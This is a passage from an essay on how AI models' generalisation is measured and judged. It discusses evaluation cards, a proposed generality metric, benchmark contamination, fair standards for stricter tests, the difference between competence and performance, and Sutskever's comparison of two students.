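Retrieval is also compatible with generalisation, at least as researchers who study people and animals use the word. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who is bitten by a German Shepherd and becomes anxious around other large dogs. The person may have formed a general belief about large dogs, or may recall the bite each time one approaches. Taylor and colleagues began collaborating to decide between these two kinds of explanation, and came to think that both are probably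 valid. They use "generalisation" for the behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. On that usage, Kambhampati could be right about how models work, but this would not show that they fail to generalise.

### One property or several

Hupkes and colleagues trace much of the confusion to researchers' different purposes. They distinguish practical, cognitive, intrinsic and fairness-related reasons for testing generalisation, and argue that the reason affects what a researcher can conclude. An engineer studying the networks that learned "jump" but failed on "jump twice" would conclude that a product built on them could fail whenever a customer used a new verb. A psychologist would conclude that the networks don't learn words as people do. Someone with an intrinsic motive, who wants to know whether the networks learned the task as intended, would conclude that they had not learned the grammar.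 A researcher concerned with fairness would need different data, such as whether a system works equally well for speakers of different dialects.

Hupkes and colleagues propose that every paper include an evaluation card, a small form recording the motive for the research, the type of generalisation tested, and the kind of difference between training and test data, along with its source and the stage at which it occurs. The card would stop people from treating a result for one type of generalisation as a result for all of them, though it would not resolve disagreements about which type matters most. Boglioni and colleagues found that scores on different unfamiliar tests did not consistently rise and fall together, which is a good reason to report the types separately.

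Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality instead. They point out that the models with the best ARC scores are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. (This is a weak objection to ARC, which Chollet did not design to predict popularity.) They define a model's generality as its average performance over all the tasks that matter:

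generality of *M* = average of *f*(*M*, *t*) over tasks *t* drawn from *Q*

*f*(*M*, *t*) is the performance of model *M* on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* describes how often each task occurs. This has been compared to designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and another looks for a hidden quality called athletic intelligence. A third aims for good average performance on all three games, which requires neither assumption.

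Two models may have the same average even though one fails on easy tasks and the other only on hard ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore also measure how widely a model's successes are spread over levels of difficulty, and use 1 divided by the spread as a second measure of generality. This measure can give a more capable model a lower score. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder gets about 3.5, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 10 gets about 0.11. The second measure is therefore only useful alongside the average.

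Neither measure depends on what was in the training data. A model that had been trained on every task in *Q* could score perfectly, and Dhar and colleagues say explicitly that they don't mean generalisation in the sense of learning theory. Their proposal suits someone choosing a model for a wide range of work, but it can't show whether the model solved a competition problem or had memorised the answer.

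### When a stricter test is fair

Chollet's and Kambhampati's arguments both give critics a reason to demand more after a success. Whether that is fair depends on what was wrong with the old test. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question "Why are manhole covers round?" The answer may at first have revealed how a candidate thinks, but now that the question appears in every collection of interview questions, it mostly reveals who has prepared. Replacing the question corrects the test without demanding more of candidates, because the interviewer still wants to know how they think.

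In 1973, the computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many people thought that a program would need such abilities to play it well. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. Critics could fairly say that chess had turned out to be a poor test of general intelligence, because anyone who understood the program could see what it lacked. But those who had believed that chess required general intelligence also had to admit their mistake.

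A critic who calls a test faulty should therefore have evidence of the fault besides the high score. OpenAI had such evidence against SWE-bench Verified once it got models to reproduce the original fixes. Sutskever's imagined critic would have it after finding the forum thread. Until then, a critic who says "it must have been in the training data somewhere" has only a reasonable suspicion, which someone should check.

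It also helps to state in advance what success on a test would show. Chollet asks test designers to do this, and he followed the rule fairly well himself. When he published ARC in 2019, he proposed it as a measure of human-like general intelligence, but he also warned that unlimited training data could produce skill at any task that developers knew about beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation's later objection to practice therefore has a basis in his original warning. Still, GPT-6 Astra has scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, and anyone who rejects that result because of practice needs better evidence of large-scale practice than Gemini's knowledge of a colour code.

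People should take the test too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. Chollet notes that people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. If a large drop in performance after a small change proved that a model had never understood a task, it would also prove that people had never understood how to find short routes. Kambhampati's tests with changed names raise a similar doubt. Changing names doesn't affect planning programs, but people would probably also make more mistakes if every familiar word were replaced with a meaningless one.

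Finally, what a model showed on an older test should still count after a stricter one is introduced. The image classifiers that lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs had still learned to recognise objects in pictures they had never seen. Critics are refusing evidence, regardless of what the model has learned, if they can't identify a fault in the test, won't name a result that would change their minds, and demand more than people can do.

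The same rules apply to enthusiasts, who can lower the standard. The announcement that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems counted finding a solution in a published paper as solving the problem, a definition nobody would have accepted before the test.

### Performance, competence and people's training data

Giving people and models the same test does not guarantee a fair comparison. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s, cognitive scientists have distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, the observable behaviour when using it (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses the distinction for language models). People who know how to multiply often make mistakes when multiplying two ten-digit numbers in their heads. They do so because their memory is limited, and nobody concludes that they don't understand multiplication.

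The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, where he considers when a machine's failures that are unlike a human's reflect a deep difference in ability and when they are superficial. Several failures from the previous sections were at least partly superficial. Phi-2's drop in performance on altered school problems disappeared once a computer did the arithmetic, and Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a better harness.

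A model's defenders can use the distinction to excuse any failure, by claiming that some obstacle hid the model's real ability. They should have to name the obstacle, remove it and test the model again. If the score stays low, as Claude's did on another game with the same harness, that obstacle doesn't explain the failure. Human scores need similar care. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that claims about how an algorithm compares with people depend on rigorous tests of both on the same task.

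It is harder to decide what counts as a person's training data. If it is only what someone has read about a subject, people learn from very few examples. If it also includes everything they have seen and heard since birth, the difference between people and models shrinks, and it may shrink further if we include evolution. We accept a person's competition result without checking whether they had already read closely matching problems, because we assume that people can't read and remember enough for this to matter much. That assumption is usually true but has rarely been tested.

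In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever compared pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, with childhood and with evolution. He thought both resembled it in some ways but differed in important ones. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models make. He accepted that evolution may explain much of human vision and movement. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, for example, but starts with excellent eyesight and years of practice at recognising cars.

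Sutskever argued that evolution can't explain people's ability in mathematics and programming in the same way, because these subjects are too recent. If people learn even these quickly and reliably, they "might just have better machine learning, period". This is plausible, but people may still use old abilities to learn recent subjects. Chollet points out that human bodies, which evolved for life on the African savanna, can also swim across lakes and play basketball. Evolution may similarly have given people mental abilities that happen to be useful in algebra. But if people inherited a very general ability to learn, this explanation is much the same as Sutskever's conclusion.

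### Sutskever's two students

Sutskever said in the interview that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", partly to explain why they did so well on difficult tests yet made strange mistakes in ordinary use. A model might fix one bug in a program but introduce a second, then fix the second but bring back the first. One explanation he suggested was that companies take inspiration from the tests they want a model to do well on when they decide what to train it on.

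Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He asked which would have the better career, and his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, chose the second. Sutskever said models are like the first student but more so, because companies collect every competition problem there is and then generate more.

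This is Chollet's argument about bought skill in a more familiar setting. The two students' results are equally real, but the second student's is better evidence of an ability to learn other things because it took so little practice. The example doesn't prove that models resemble the first student, since both students are imaginary and Patel's answer about them was a guess. Some later results also fit the comparison less well. For example, practice on competition problems can hardly explain GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. But the proof doesn't show that Astra learned mathematics from as little material as a mathematician does, and such efficiency was a large part of what Sutskever meant.

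Sutskever said in 2024 that standards for generalisation have risen a great deal, and in 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. The two statements are compatible, because the first compares what people demand of models now with what they demanded in the past, and the second compares models with people. He had also said in 2024 that models probably don't generalise as well as people, so only the word "dramatically" was new in 2025.
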